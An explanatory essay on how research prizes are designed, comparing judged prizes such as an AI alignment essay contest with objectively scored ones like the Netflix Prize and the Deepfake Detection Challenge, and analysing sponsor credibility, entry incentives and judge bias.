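# Judged and Objectively Scored Research Prizes, and Whether Sponsors Can Be Trusted to Pay

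## What it means for a research prize to be judged or scored

A research prize is money that a person or organization, the sponsor, promises to whoever produces a certain piece of research. Governments have offered such prizes for centuries, including the Longitude Prize of 1714 for a better way to find a ship's position at sea. According to *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a review by Challenge Works, which has run more than 100 of them, prizes lost ground to patents and research grants in the early twentieth century and began to return in the 1990s. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, cite a count of 219 prizes worth at least $100,000 each. Prizes that set a goal in advance made up 3% of the money before 1991 and 78% by 2007.

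Suppose a foundation promises two prizes of $50,000 each. The first is for the team whose program best predicts river levels at 200 gauges. The foundation has kept back a year of readings, and the team with the lowest average error on them wins. The second is for the best essay on aligning AI, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Five researchers will read the essays and choose the winner.

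The river offer is an objectively scored prize, meaning that a measurement or test decides the winner and anyone who repeats it gets the same result. Once the foundation publishes the readings, a losing team can recompute every entry's error and check who won. The essay offer is a judged prize, meaning that people decide the winner by assessing the entries. A losing essayist may think the winning essay is worse than their own, but can't check the result by recomputing it. Among real prizes, the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings resembles the river offer, and the AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2018 resembles the essay offer.

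Many prizes are partly judged and partly scored. Even the river prize, which ranks teams by arithmetic, needs rules on who may enter, how often a team may submit, whether teams may use outside data, and what happens if someone gets hold of the hidden readings. Disqualifying a team under those rules takes judgment. A judged prize can come with a rubric, a published list of criteria on which judges give marks. A rubric narrows the judges' choice but does not make the result repeatable, since two people can mark the same essay's originality differently. Some contests have both measurable aims and aims that need judgment. The Progressive Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for an energy-efficient car. Engineers could test its target of 100 miles per gallon (or the equivalent in other fuels), but as Challenge Works recounts, the prize's designers also cared whether people would want the car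 and whether factories could build it.

### Quality that people can see and quality that a court can check

Economists call quality observable when both sides can see it, and verifiable when one side can prove it to an outside party such as a court. A program's error on river data is verifiable, but an essay's quality is at best observable. Suppose the foundation recognizes an essay as excellent but announces that no entry deserved the money, and the author sues. The court would have to decide whether an essay on AI alignment was any good, and could do little except call experts, who may disagree with each other.

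The difference between judged and scored prizes matters because a court cannot order payment on a condition that it cannot check. In *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) contrast a reward for "work to improve pandemic preparedness" with one for a universal vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. A funder can always claim that a result fell short of the first target, but has much less room to do so with the second.

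Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, models how a researcher's effort depends on whether a court can verify success. The researcher tries to produce an innovation worth V to a buyer. Effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs the researcher g(e). If a court can verify success, the buyer can promise a reward y, and the researcher works up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it earns, g′(e) = y. If the two cannot describe the innovation beforehand, the buyer can refuse a successful one and pretend that nothing useful came out. They then bargain over the finished innovation, and Tirole assumes that they split its value equally. Any promise above V/2 is therefore worth only V/2. As an invented example, let V be $100,000 and let effort cost $100,000 × e². An enforceable reward of $80,000 gives a 40% chance of success. If the researcher expects the buyer to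 bargain it down to $50,000, the chance is 25%.

Economists disagree about how serious a limit this is. Tirole points out that when several parties have seen the same fact, a well-designed contract can generally get them to reveal it, even though the court never saw it. The exception is a fact that no longer affects what either side wants, such as an employee's past services to a firm. An essay the sponsor has already read looks much like this, because the sponsor has had the benefit and would rather keep the money whether the essay was good or bad.

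### Four problems with judged prizes

An invented entrant, Mara, will serve as the example for all four. She is considering entering the essay contest, and would have to give up $8,000 of paid work to write her essay.

Judge discretion is the freedom the rules give judges to decide who wins, how much they win, and whether anyone wins. Under the foundation's rules, the panel "may award up to $50,000", so it can pick Mara's essay as the best, give her $5,000, and return the rest to the foundation without breaking a rule. Sponsors have decent reasons to want this freedom, since they cannot foresee what will arrive and do not want to spend $50,000 on a weak field. But it also allows bad decisions. Tirole suggests that governments still rely on patents, even though prizes would in theory be better, because people do not trust a judge to set the reward afterward. The judge might be incompetent,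 have little reason to study the matter, or collude with one side. There is some historical evidence for this distrust. The economic historian Zorina Khan, in work that Challenge Works summarizes, found arbitrary decisions and bias in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century prizes.

Ambiguous criteria would trouble Mara even if the judges had no say over the money. The rules ask for essays that "make progress on alignment". She writes a careful definition that clears up an old confusion, while the panel was hoping for a proposal that an engineer could try next month. Both readings fit the rules. Other entrants look up what the judges have praised before and write that. Sponsors who notice the confusion halfway through may reword the criteria, but entrants who then come to see the judging as subjective may leave.

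Sponsor credibility is how confident contestants are that the sponsor will pay the promised prize to a deserving entry. Mara puts her chance of writing the best essay at one in four, which makes the prize worth $12,500 to her on average, more than her $8,000 cost of entering. If she also thinks there is only a 60% chance that the foundation will pay the best essay in full, the figure drops to $7,500 and she stays out, even if the foundation is honest.

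Hold-up happens when one side worsens the terms after the other has spent effort or revealed an idea it cannot take back. Hart (2017) illustrates it in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* with a power plant that builds next to a coal mine. Ten years later, the mine can lawfully supply coal with a high ash content and charge a high price for anything better, because the plant has no other supplier nearby. The plant's owners may foresee this and never build there. Mara is in a weaker position than the plant. A team in the river contest can submit its predictions and keep its program until it is paid, but Mara's essay reveals the idea itself, and the foundation's own researchers can use it the day they read it. The closest case in Tirole's model is a researcher whose results belong to the buyer from the start. The researcher's reward falls to zero, leaving only curiosity, ego or career hopes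 to motivate effort.

### Why an essay on alignment has no automatic score

Much alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue intended goals, is experimental. Researchers train models, test them, try to provoke failures and report results that others can check by the usual scientific methods. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this from what he calls conceptual alignment research, which neither experiments nor formal methods such as mathematical proof can readily evaluate. Conceptual research relies more on argument and definition than on experiment.

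A typical question for a judged prize is whether a very capable system that behaved well in every test would still behave well once nobody could switch it off. One researcher argues that it would not, another replies that the argument uses "goal" in two senses, and a third proposes a better definition. An automatic score needs something to compare an entry with, such as hidden readings or a finish line, and this question offers nothing like that. Experiments on present systems give hints about a future one, but the future system doesn't exist yet to be tested. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but the dispute is usually about whether those assumptions fit the system that worries the sponsor.

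That leaves people reading the argument and thinking about it, which Carlsmith regards as a comparatively weak way to evaluate anything. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues go further in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, arguing that alignment research contains many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A bigger panel of prize judges would average out random mistakes, but not systematic ones that all its members share.

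A sponsor could have a language model grade the essays, freeze its settings and let anyone rerun it. The scores would then be repeatable, but they would measure what that model rates highly, and entrants who could run the grader themselves would soon tailor their essays to it.

### Ranked, threshold and retroactive prizes

Whether a prize is judged or scored is separate from what an entry must do to win. In a ranked contest, the best entry wins a fixed prize, however good or bad it is. A threshold prize pays only if an entry reaches a stated standard. Clancy and colleagues call these relative and absolute prizes. Their example of a threshold prize is the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometers twice in two weeks. Their example of a ranked prize is the DARPA Grand Challenge, in which the US defense research agency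 offered $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course. That contest also had a threshold, because a vehicle had to complete the course to win.

A judged prize can be a ranked contest, such as one for "the best essay", or a threshold prize, such as one for "any essay that solves the problem", where only the judges can apply the standard. Ranking is especially attractive when quality is unverifiable, and Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, study contests as a way to buy innovations under those conditions. But a ranked contest can easily turn into a threshold prize if the rules let the judges decide that even the best entry was not good enough. A sponsor can prevent this with a prize guarantee, a commitment to choose and pay some entry whatever the quality.

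A retroactive prize rewards work already finished, with no contest announced beforehand. The sponsor therefore has made no promise to researchers that it could break. However, it cannot steer effort toward a particular question, except to the extent that researchers come to expect more such rewards.

### Choosing between a prize and a grant

A research prize pays for a result, whereas a grant pays for the effort of researchers whom the funder picks in advance. The sponsor of a prize therefore doesn't need to know beforehand who can produce the result or how. But contestants must cover their own costs until the prize is paid, which can shut out capable people without savings or backers. They also have reason to keep their findings from one another.

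Evidence on how well prizes work is thin. Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that tried to measure whether prizes announced in advance cause more innovation. It covers the Royal Agricultural Society of England's shows from 1839 to 1939, which had nearly 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries. In one version of the analysis, each additional medal was associated with 8% more patents. Kudymowa and colleagues trust the direction of that result but doubt that findings about Victorian farm machinery apply well to modern prizes. They found firmer evidence for prizes that honor past work. A study of 405 scientific prizes compared the topics they rewarded with similar topics that won nothing. In the five to ten years after an award, the rewarded topics drew 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers. These increases show that attention moved toward the rewarded topics, but they don't show that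 the research got better.

One randomized trial used a judged contest. Thermo Fisher Scientific, a maker of laboratory equipment, hosted it, and 184 participants designed software to help small clinics in Mexico share medical devices. Some competed for a single prize of $15,000 and others for the same sum split among the ten best proposals. Judges rated the single-prize entries as more novel but about equal in overall quality. The trial had no group of grant recipients, so it did not compare prizes with grants.

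The reviews disagree less than they seem to about choosing between prizes and grants. Challenge Works reports a consensus that prizes complement grants and do not replace them, while Kudymowa and colleagues see no consensus in economic theory on when to prefer one to the other. Both repeat the rule of thumb that prizes suit problems where the goal is clear but the path to it is unknown, though Kudymowa and colleagues had low confidence in the rule because they could not tell where it came from. Conceptual alignment research fits the rule badly because it is largely unclear what a solution would look like, as well as how to reach one.

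Clancy and colleagues still see a use for prizes in such cases. They ask whether a funder can state the problem, specify a verifiable solution, and identify capable researchers in advance. AI safety is their example of a problem that a funder can state without being able to specify the solution, which rules out a threshold prize. If the funder can identify capable researchers, they favor research contracts, joint ventures or an actively managed program. If not, they prefer a ranked contest. They argue for this advice but do not test it. Their example of a ranked contest is also a race, which can be ranked with a stopwatch, while an essay contest needs a panel to rank the entries.

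## Why a fixed prize is easier to believe than a reward for quality

A sponsor that ranks essays still has to decide what to pay for them. If it ties payment to quality, it can save money by understating quality. Suppose the foundation promises $30,000 for an excellent essay and $5,000 for a competent one, and an excellent essay arrives. The foundation can save $25,000 by calling it competent, and the author cannot prove in court that it was excellent. Researchers who expect this will plan on getting $5,000.

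Now suppose the foundation promises $30,000 to the best essay it receives, however good or bad it is. The foundation can still lie about which essay is best, but lying saves it no money, because it pays $30,000 either way. A court can also easily check whether the foundation sent $30,000 to one of the entrants.

The argument comes from labor economics. James Malcomson (1984), in *Work Incentives, Hierarchy, and Internal Labor Markets*, asked how a firm can motivate employees when they cannot verify its opinion of their work. A promise to pay each employee for performance is not credible, because the firm would always report poor performance afterward to cut its wage bill. Payment by rank can still work, because the firm commits to a fixed set of rewards and uses its private opinion only to decide who gets them. Malcomson thought this might help explain why firms promote from within and attach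 wages to jobs more than to people.

The argument holds only if there are at least two contestants. A lone entrant who is sure to win $30,000 has no reason to write a good essay. With rivals, entrants have to work to win, and the sponsor's promise is believable because the sum is fixed.

### Taylor's research tournament

Curtis Taylor's *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995) models research contests in which the sponsor cannot observe researchers' effort and a court cannot verify their results. The sponsor names a prize in advance and pays it to the contestant whose innovation it values most.

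In each period of the model, a contestant may pay a fixed cost to make one attempt at an innovation. The quality of each attempt is drawn at random from a known distribution that is the same for everyone, and nobody sees a rival's results. Contestants keep their earlier results, so a bad attempt wastes money but does not spoil a good one. After the last period, each contestant submits their best result, and the highest quality wins.

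A contestant therefore has to decide, after each attempt, whether to pay for another. In Taylor's model, each contestant chooses a quality level and stops as soon as it has a result at least that good. Another attempt helps only if it beats the contestant's best result so far, and the better that result is, the smaller the likely gain. The contestant sets the stopping level where the extra chance of winning is worth exactly what another attempt costs. This level is the same in every period, however many remain. In the game's only equilibrium, all contestants use the same level.

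Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, give a formula for the stopping level. Let N be the number of contestants, k the most attempts each can make, c the cost of an attempt and W the prize. Let a be the share of attempts that fall below the stopping level, so that a = 0.6 means stopping with something better than 60% of attempts. Then

c/W = (1 − a) × [(1 − a^(kN)) / (N(1 − a^k)) − a^(k(N−1))]

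The right-hand side is the increase in the chance of winning from one more attempt, for a contestant exactly at the stopping level. The factor 1 − a is the probability that the attempt beats that level, and the bracket is the average increase in the chance of winning when it does. The right-hand side does not depend on the shape of the quality distribution.

Suppose the prize is $30,000, each essay draft costs $4,000, and each entrant has time for at most two drafts. Draft quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100. Solving the formula for different numbers of entrants gives the following.

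| Entrants | Quality at which an entrant stops after one draft | Total spent by all entrants | Average quality of the winning essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | $12,700 | 78.5 |
| 3 | 63 | $19,600 | 84.5 |
| 4 | 61 | $25,700 | 87.5 |
| 5 | 48 | $29,600 | 88.8 |
| 6 | 25 | $30,000 | 88.6 |
| 7 | 7 | $30,000 | 88.3 |

If anyone may enter, seven people will, since an eighth would push total costs above the prize. The winning essay is then slightly worse than with five entrants, and the entrants together spend as much on writing as the prize is worth. Taylor concluded that free entry is not optimal, because each researcher does less work as the number of entrants grows.

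Ozdenoren and Erkurt found an error in that reasoning. Taylor's derivation accounted for the way a new rival lowers everyone's chance of winning, which discourages work. It left out that a new rival also makes it riskier to settle for a middling draft, since somebody is more likely to have a better one. When attempts cost little, this second effect is stronger as the field starts to grow, and contestants become choosier. In the table, entrants hold out for more in a field of three than in a field of two, and for less after that. Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor (2026), according to Ozdenoren and Erkurt, independently found the same omission. The case against unlimited entry still holds, because at any given cost per attempt, a large enough field discourages everyone in it.

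The sponsor cares what entrants spend because their spending limits the entry fee it can charge. With two entrants, each expects $15,000 in prize money and spends about $6,400 on drafts, which leaves $8,600. The sponsor can charge each of them nearly that much and still fill both places. The two fees return about $17,300, so the contest costs the sponsor about $12,700, the same amount the entrants spent on writing. With five entrants, almost nothing is left to cover a fee, and the contest costs the sponsor nearly the full $30,000. Moving from four entrants to five costs the sponsor about $3,900 and improves the winning essay by about one point. Taylor showed that a sponsor who limits the field and charges for entry can get an efficient amount of research.

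In a judged prize, entrants who already doubt that the foundation will pay $30,000 are unlikely to send it the $8,600 fee first.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that two entrants is the best number, whatever the distribution of quality, if contestants can make as many attempts as they like. Larger fields do better if attempts are limited and the best results are worth enormously more than typical ones. A sponsor who wants one remarkable essay within a few months is closer to the second case.

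Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, tested Taylor's model on 103 students at the University of New Mexico. The students paid for random numbers between 0 and 999, and the highest number in each group won a prize. Most seemed to follow a stopping rule, though not all chose the level that Taylor's equilibrium requires. The errors largely canceled out, and the average winning number moved in the predicted direction whenever the experimenters changed the rules. The fit was worst in long contests with many competitors, where the most eager players spent too much. The experiment supports Taylor's account of how people search, but it could not test whether they trust a sponsor, because a computer compared the numbers and the prize was certain.

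### How doubt about payment reduces entry

Suppose five equally able researchers are considering competing for the foundation's $30,000, and entering costs each of them $4,000 in lost work. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth $6,000 if payment is certain. If they put the probability of payment at p, that chance is worth $6,000 × p, so entering covers its cost only if p is at least two-thirds.

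If researchers think a prize W will be paid with probability p, and entering costs each of them c, the prize supports at most pW/c entrants. If payment is certain, $30,000 supports seven entrants, each of whom can expect about $4,290. An eighth would reduce that to $3,750, which is less than the cost of entering. If the researchers think there is only a 50% chance of payment, the prize is worth $15,000 to them and supports three.

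Doubt about payment also leads entrants to do less work. In Taylor's model, a prize that contestants think has a 50% chance of being paid has the same effect as a certain prize half the size. With three entrants and the costs in the table, halving the prize lowers the stopping level from 63 to 24, and most entrants would then submit their first draft.

A sponsor can offset contestants' doubt about payment by offering a larger prize. In *Prizes and Lemons*, Ding and Wolfstetter (2009) note that the smallest prize that attracts two contestants is twice the cost of entry. To attract five contestants at an entry cost of $4,000 each, the foundation would have to offer $20,000 if payment were certain, and $40,000 if contestants thought it only 50% likely. But a larger prize also increases what the foundation would save by refusing to pay, so raising the prize may deepen the doubt.

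The calculation ignores the essay's value outside the contest and differences in how much researchers trust the sponsor. A researcher who can publish the essay anyway loses less by entering. If the essay is worth $2,000 to its author without the prize, the net cost halves, and even odds of payment are again enough to support seven entrants. Researchers who know the foundation's staff may be sure of payment while strangers are not, in which case most entrants will be people the staff know. Some sponsors on online platforms guarantee payment and others do not, so comparing their contests is a way to check how much any of this affects real contestants.

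### Refusing to pay anyone

Malcomson's argument depends on the sponsor having to pay somebody. It fails if only the judges can apply the threshold for winning, because the foundation can then again save $30,000 by calling good work bad.

A threshold does not always create this temptation. Ding and Wolfstetter mention a contest in the early 1990s for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won but never collected the prize, because it did not sell the required 250,000 units within five years. That condition was harsh, but anyone could count the units sold. In the longitude contest, by contrast, astronomers dominated the committee that controlled the prize, and they tried to withhold it from the clockmaker John Harrison.

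Sponsors fear a weak field, but one becomes less likely as more people enter. If each entrant submits one essay with an even chance of being below average for its kind, all the essays will be below average a quarter of the time in a field of two and about 3% of the time in a field of five. However, this assumes the sponsor knows what an average essay is like. On a new question, every essay might be useless.

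A sponsor can compromise by guaranteeing part of the money. If the foundation guarantees $20,000 to the best of five essays and reserves the other $10,000 for an outstanding essay, each entrant expects $4,000 from the guaranteed part. That covers the cost of entry even for someone who believes the $10,000 will never be paid.

The sponsor could also give up the money whatever the judges decide. The foundation could place $30,000 with an independent agent, who pays it to the winner or, if the judges reject every entry, to an unrelated charity. Economists reached a similar idea by studying a single employee whose work only the employer can assess. Lang (2023), in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*, recounts earlier work showing that ordinary contracts cannot motivate such an employee if the employer keeps whatever the employee does not get, so some of the money has to go to a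 third party after a bad evaluation. Bentley MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation*, was among those who proved this. MacLeod also found that the best contract leaves smaller gaps in pay between good and middling work than a contract based on a verifiable measure could.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, it works only if the sponsor gains nothing from the third party's share. If the foundation would have given that charity $30,000 anyway, it again saves money by refusing to pay the author. Second, the two sides can strike a deal afterward. Once the foundation has called an essay bad, it and the author would both rather split the $30,000 than let the third party have it. A foundation that expects such a deal has a reason to call every essay bad. A ranked contest largely avoids the second problem, because the money one entrant loses goes to another, who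 will not agree to give it up.

Lang proposes to replace the third party with random pay. Suppose a good essay earns $30,000 for certain, and a bad one earns a coin toss between $60,000 and nothing. The foundation pays $30,000 on average in both cases, so it has no reason to lie about quality. An author who dislikes risk prefers the certain sum, so tries to write a good essay. After the toss, one side is better off than before and will refuse to renegotiate. This may suit an employer with one employee, but in a prize open to the public it would attract many people with bad essays.

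### Judges who favor, collude or skim

So far the sponsor has also been the judge, but sponsors usually appoint a panel. Its members do not save money by refusing an award, though they may have other motives. In *Delegating performance evaluation*, Letina, Liu and Netzer (2020) study a sponsor who cannot see how hard people worked and depends on a reviewer who can. The reviewer cares about both the sponsor's interests and the people under review, but only the reviewer knows how much weight each gets.

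If the reviewer's report could change the total paid out, a reviewer who is fond of the contestants would exaggerate their work to get them more money, and one who mainly wants to protect the sponsor's budget would understate it. The total must therefore be the same whatever the reviewer reports.

Fixing the total is not enough, because a kind reviewer may still misreport. Suppose two contestants each get $15,000 if both worked hard, but if one shirked, the other gets all $30,000. A reviewer who cares only about the sponsor's money has no reason to misreport, since the sponsor pays $30,000 either way. But a reviewer with the slightest sympathy for contestants who dislike risk would rather see them share the money, and will report that both worked hard. The contestants know this, and both shirk. Letina and colleagues show that the sponsor can do no better than to fix the division as well as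 the total, leaving the reviewer to decide only who gets which prize. By this reasoning, it would be a mistake to let the panel "divide $30,000 among the entrants as it sees fit." The foundation could not save money that way, but kind judges might give every entrant $6,000.

When contestants dislike risk, the best division in this model gives one person nothing and everyone else equal prizes. With five entrants and $30,000, that means four prizes of $7,500. But the model assumes a sponsor who wants steady effort from everyone, while the sponsor of a research prize usually wants one very good entry. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that when contestants are indifferent to risk and can make unlimited attempts, it makes no difference how the sponsor divides a fixed budget among the other ranks, as long as last place gets nothing.

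A fixed prize removes the reviewer's reason to lie but doesn't give them a reason to be honest. The reviewer doesn't mind who wins, so a small preference for one contestant is enough to decide the result. The foundation could pay the full $30,000 as promised, but to a judge's former student. The p in the entry calculation should be the probability that the money goes to a deserving entry. If Mara thinks there is a 40% chance that the panel has already picked a friend, p is 60%, and she stays out of the five-person contest even though payment is guaranteed.

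Letina and colleagues suggest blind review, where judges see the work but not who submitted it. In a small research field this may not hide much, since the judges may know who has been arguing for what. Letina and colleagues add that even without blind review, a contest leaves less room for favoritism than a pool of money that the reviewer can divide freely.

Bias can also be hard to detect later. MacLeod found that discrimination against a person lowers both their pay and their performance. If a panel tends to mark down outsiders, outsiders will put less effort into their essays, and their essays will be worse. An audit that compares prizes with the quality of the essays will then find less bias than there was.

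Collusion undermines a fixed prize more directly. If the foundation awards $30,000 to a partner who quietly returns $25,000, the prize has cost it $5,000. Contestants can also collude by all agreeing to do little work. Letina and colleagues cite a study of a British farm where workers did this when their pay depended on how they compared with one another. Such agreements depend on people seeing each other's output, so they are less likely among strangers who submit essays from different countries. Letina and colleagues also mention a proposal to appoint several judges to guard against collusion between contestants and a judge.

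Even an honest judge may not read carefully. Reading five long essays properly might take 20 hours, and the foundation cannot see how long a judge spent. Letina and colleagues deliberately leave this problem out of their model, but they note a related one. Any contract that gives the reviewer no reason to lie also has an equilibrium in which the reviewer's report is unrelated to quality and the contestants, knowing this, do no work.

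Suppose the judges identify the best of five essays with probability q and otherwise pick at random. An entrant who starts level with the others and makes their essay clearly the best raises their chance of winning by 0.8 × q. This adds $24,000 to their expected winnings if the judges are perfect, and only $6,000 if q is one-quarter. Careless judging doesn't drive entrants away, because five equal entrants still have a one-in-five chance each, but it leads them to write worse essays. Paying judges by the hour does not fix this, though choosing judges who care about the question might. Letina and colleagues observe that a reviewer who simply wants better work to win does not disrupt the contest.

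### When future contests make a sponsor pay

A court may be able to order payment of a guaranteed prize, but few researchers will sue a foundation in another country over $30,000. Sponsors often keep their promises because they want people to enter next time. In MacLeod and Malcomson's (1989) analysis of employment, employers and workers likewise keep promises that no court can enforce, because each side would lose by ending the relationship.

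For a prize, suppose that every future contest is worth v to the sponsor after it has paid the winner. Let d be its discount factor, meaning what a dollar in the next round is worth to it today. If the sponsor refuses to pay this time, nobody enters again and it loses all the later contests. Their value today is dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). The sponsor pays if

dv/(1 − d) ≥ W

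Suppose each future contest is worth $10,000 to the sponsor and the prize is $30,000. At a discount factor of 0.8, all future contests together are worth $40,000 today, so the sponsor pays. At 0.7, they are worth about $23,300, so the sponsor keeps the prize. At 0.75, they are worth exactly as much as the prize.

The discount factor includes the chance that there will be no next round. A foundation that values next year's money at 95 cents on the dollar, but has a one-in-four chance of losing interest or running out of funds, has a factor of about 0.71, which is too low for it to pay. A sponsor that plans a single contest has a factor of zero, so contestants can't rely on its interest in attracting future entrants. If a sponsor announces in advance which contest will be the last, it has no reason to pay in that one, so nobody enters. It then has nothing to lose by cheating in the contest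 before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier contest, back to the first.

The condition also limits the size of a believable prize. If the factor is 0.8 and each future contest is worth $10,000 to the sponsor, the most it can credibly promise is $40,000. For a prize of $100,000, each future contest would have to be worth $25,000. Lang makes the same point about employment, where the value of continuing the relationship limits how much can depend on a subjective evaluation.

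All this assumes that researchers can tell when a sponsor has cheated, which they often can't with a threshold prize. If the foundation announces that no essay was good enough, it may be lying, or the essays may really have been poor. Researchers who forgive every refusal give it no reason to be honest. Suppose they leave after any refusal, and in one contest in five no essay really is good enough. Each contest then has a one-in-five chance of being the last, however honest the foundation is. At a discount factor of 0.8, the value of future contests to the foundation falls from $40,000 to about $22,200, and a sponsor that would have paid a guaranteed prize no longer pays at all. Under a prize guarantee, researchers only have to find out whether anyone received the money.

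## Contests scored on hidden data: the Netflix Prize and the Deepfake Detection Challenge

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. This was a threshold prize, but the threshold was a number, so Netflix could not easily reject good work to avoid paying.

### How Netflix scored the entries

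Under its published rules, Netflix (2006) gave contestants about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by 480,000 anonymous customers on nearly 18,000 films. Contestants had to predict the withheld rating for each of a further 2.8 million pairs of customer and film.

Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and real ratings. Suppose a program predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars for films that a customer rated 5, 3 and 3. It is off by 1, 0 and 2, the squares average 5/3, and the RMSE is 1.29. Netflix's own program, Cinematch, had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the ratings that would decide the prize. The target was 90% of that, or 0.8572, and Netflix promised that later improvements to Cinematch would not change the target. Each year, a team that beat the previous best by at least 1% could also win a Progress Prize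 of $50,000.

Netflix split the withheld ratings at random into two parts, called quiz and test, and did not disclose which rating was in which. The contest website posted each entry's error on the quiz part, but only the test part counted toward the prize. If the posted error had counted, a team could have entered many slightly different sets of predictions and kept whichever changes lowered the error, fitting its program to those ratings without getting better at predicting others. The original rules also limited each team to one entry a week.

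According to UC San Diego's *Netflix Takes Cues from UCSD Competition* (2006), Charles Elkan, a computer scientist whom Netflix paid to help design the contest, proposed the separate final data, the public leaderboard and a closing phase. Once any entry passed the target on the quiz ratings, all teams would have 30 days to submit something better, so nobody could win with a last-minute entry that barely met the target.

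The closing phase began on June 26, 2009, according to an email from Netflix that a reader posted on Slashdot, a technology news site. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three earlier teams, had passed the target. Other competitors joined forces as The Ensemble. Netflix dated the winning entry from BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos to 24 minutes before the contest closed in its award announcement. The Ensemble submitted its entry with four minutes left and went ahead by 0.01% on the public leaderboard, according to Slashdot's *Netflix Prize Contest Ends, Down To the Wire*.

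On the hidden test ratings, both teams had an RMSE of 0.8567. The rules rounded errors to four decimal places and ranked the earlier of two tied entries first, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the $1 million because it had submitted about 20 minutes earlier. The four-decimal cutoff was arbitrary, but Netflix had chosen it almost three years before, when neither team had formed.

### What winners had to disclose, and when

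When the contest opened, a reader commenting on Techdirt's *Winner Take All Outsourcing* (2006) predicted that Netflix would collect the entries, say nobody had reached the 10% target, and release a new system built from the entrants' code.

Netflix could not have done this, because it did not receive the losers' code. An entry was a file of predicted ratings, which does not show how the program made them. Once an entry had qualified and come up for judging, its team had one week to hand over the source code and a description from which another computer scientist could reproduce the result. A team that missed the deadline lost its place to the next qualifying entry.

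The panel consisted of Elkan, another professor and two Netflix engineers. In an essay contest, entrants might well object to a panel that included two of the sponsor's employees and its former consultant. Here the judges only had to confirm that an entry's code and description could reasonably have produced its predictions, which took them several weeks. The winners then had to license their method to Netflix, but they could license it to other companies too. Netflix promised to publish the description but not the code.

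A team that reached this stage still took some risk, because the rules let Netflix freely use any ideas its staff remembered from reading a submission. A team whose code failed the check would have shown its method to two Netflix engineers for nothing.

Another Techdirt reader suspected that a cleverly worded contest would let the sponsor take many small improvements without paying for any. Netflix did get small improvements from the Progress Prizes, but it paid $50,000 for each prize. Winners had to publish their methods, which also showed the remaining teams what the leaders were doing. By 2009, Netflix was already using ideas from two of those methods.

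### Why Netflix had little room to refuse

To avoid paying, Netflix would have had to lie about a team's error on the test ratings. A big lie would have been hard to believe given the team's quiz score, because the quiz and test ratings were random samples of the same data and a program should do about equally well on both, as Cinematch did (0.9514 on one and 0.9525 on the other). Netflix might have got away with misreporting an entry that passed by a thousandth, but only until the contest ended. It had promised to release the withheld ratings then, and any team could have used them to recompute its own score.

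The fine print protected contestants much less. Netflix could amend the rules at any time by posting a notice, and could cancel the contest after October 2, 2011. Disputes went to arbitration, and contestants agreed in advance that they could recover no more than their out-of-pocket costs. A cheated winner therefore could not claim the $1 million, even though a court or arbitrator could easily have checked whether an entry reached 0.8572.

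Contestants could therefore rely on publicity more than on the law. If Netflix had broken its promise, thousands of programmers could have proved it, and Netflix wanted them to enter again. It announced a second $1 million contest moments after paying for the first, but canceled it in 2010 over concerns about customers' privacy.

### How Facebook scored deepfake detectors

In December 2019 Facebook, now Meta, opened the Deepfake Detection Challenge on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Contestants wrote programs to detect deepfakes, here meaning videos in which software had replaced one person's face with another's. The contest ranked entries and offered $1 million in prizes, including $500,000 for first place. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants had submitted 35,109 models by the close on March 31, 2020.

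For each video, a program gave the probability p that it was fake. The contest page, of which a GitHub user, sazio (2020), kept a copy, scored these probabilities by log loss:

log loss = −(1/n) × Σ [y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of videos, y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real video, and the logarithm is natural. A program that gives a fake video a 90% probability of being fake adds 0.105 to the sum. If the video is real, the same answer adds 2.303. Lower scores are better, and the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.693. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that about 40% of the submissions did worse than that.

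The public leaderboard used 4,000 videos that contestants never saw. The final ranking used another 10,000, half found on the internet and half made from new footage of paid actors. Each team chose two final entries. Kaggle passed the teams' code to Facebook, which ran it on the 10,000 videos and sent the predictions back for scoring.

Contestants in the Deepfake Detection Challenge had to trust Facebook more than Netflix Prize contestants had to trust Netflix, because they handed over working code before they knew whether they had won. Dolhansky and colleagues, who organized the contest for Facebook, also announced the release of only half of the final videos, the half that came from actors, so outsiders could not recompute the full scores. Still, none of the competitors quoted in press coverage of the results disputed the scores.

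The hidden videos changed the order a great deal. These were the five winners:

| Final place | Team | Place on public leaderboard | Log loss on hidden videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.42798 |
| 2 | WM | 37 | 0.42842 |
| 3 | NtechLab | 6 | 0.43452 |
| 4 | Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.43476 |
| 5 | The Medics | 17 | 0.43711 |

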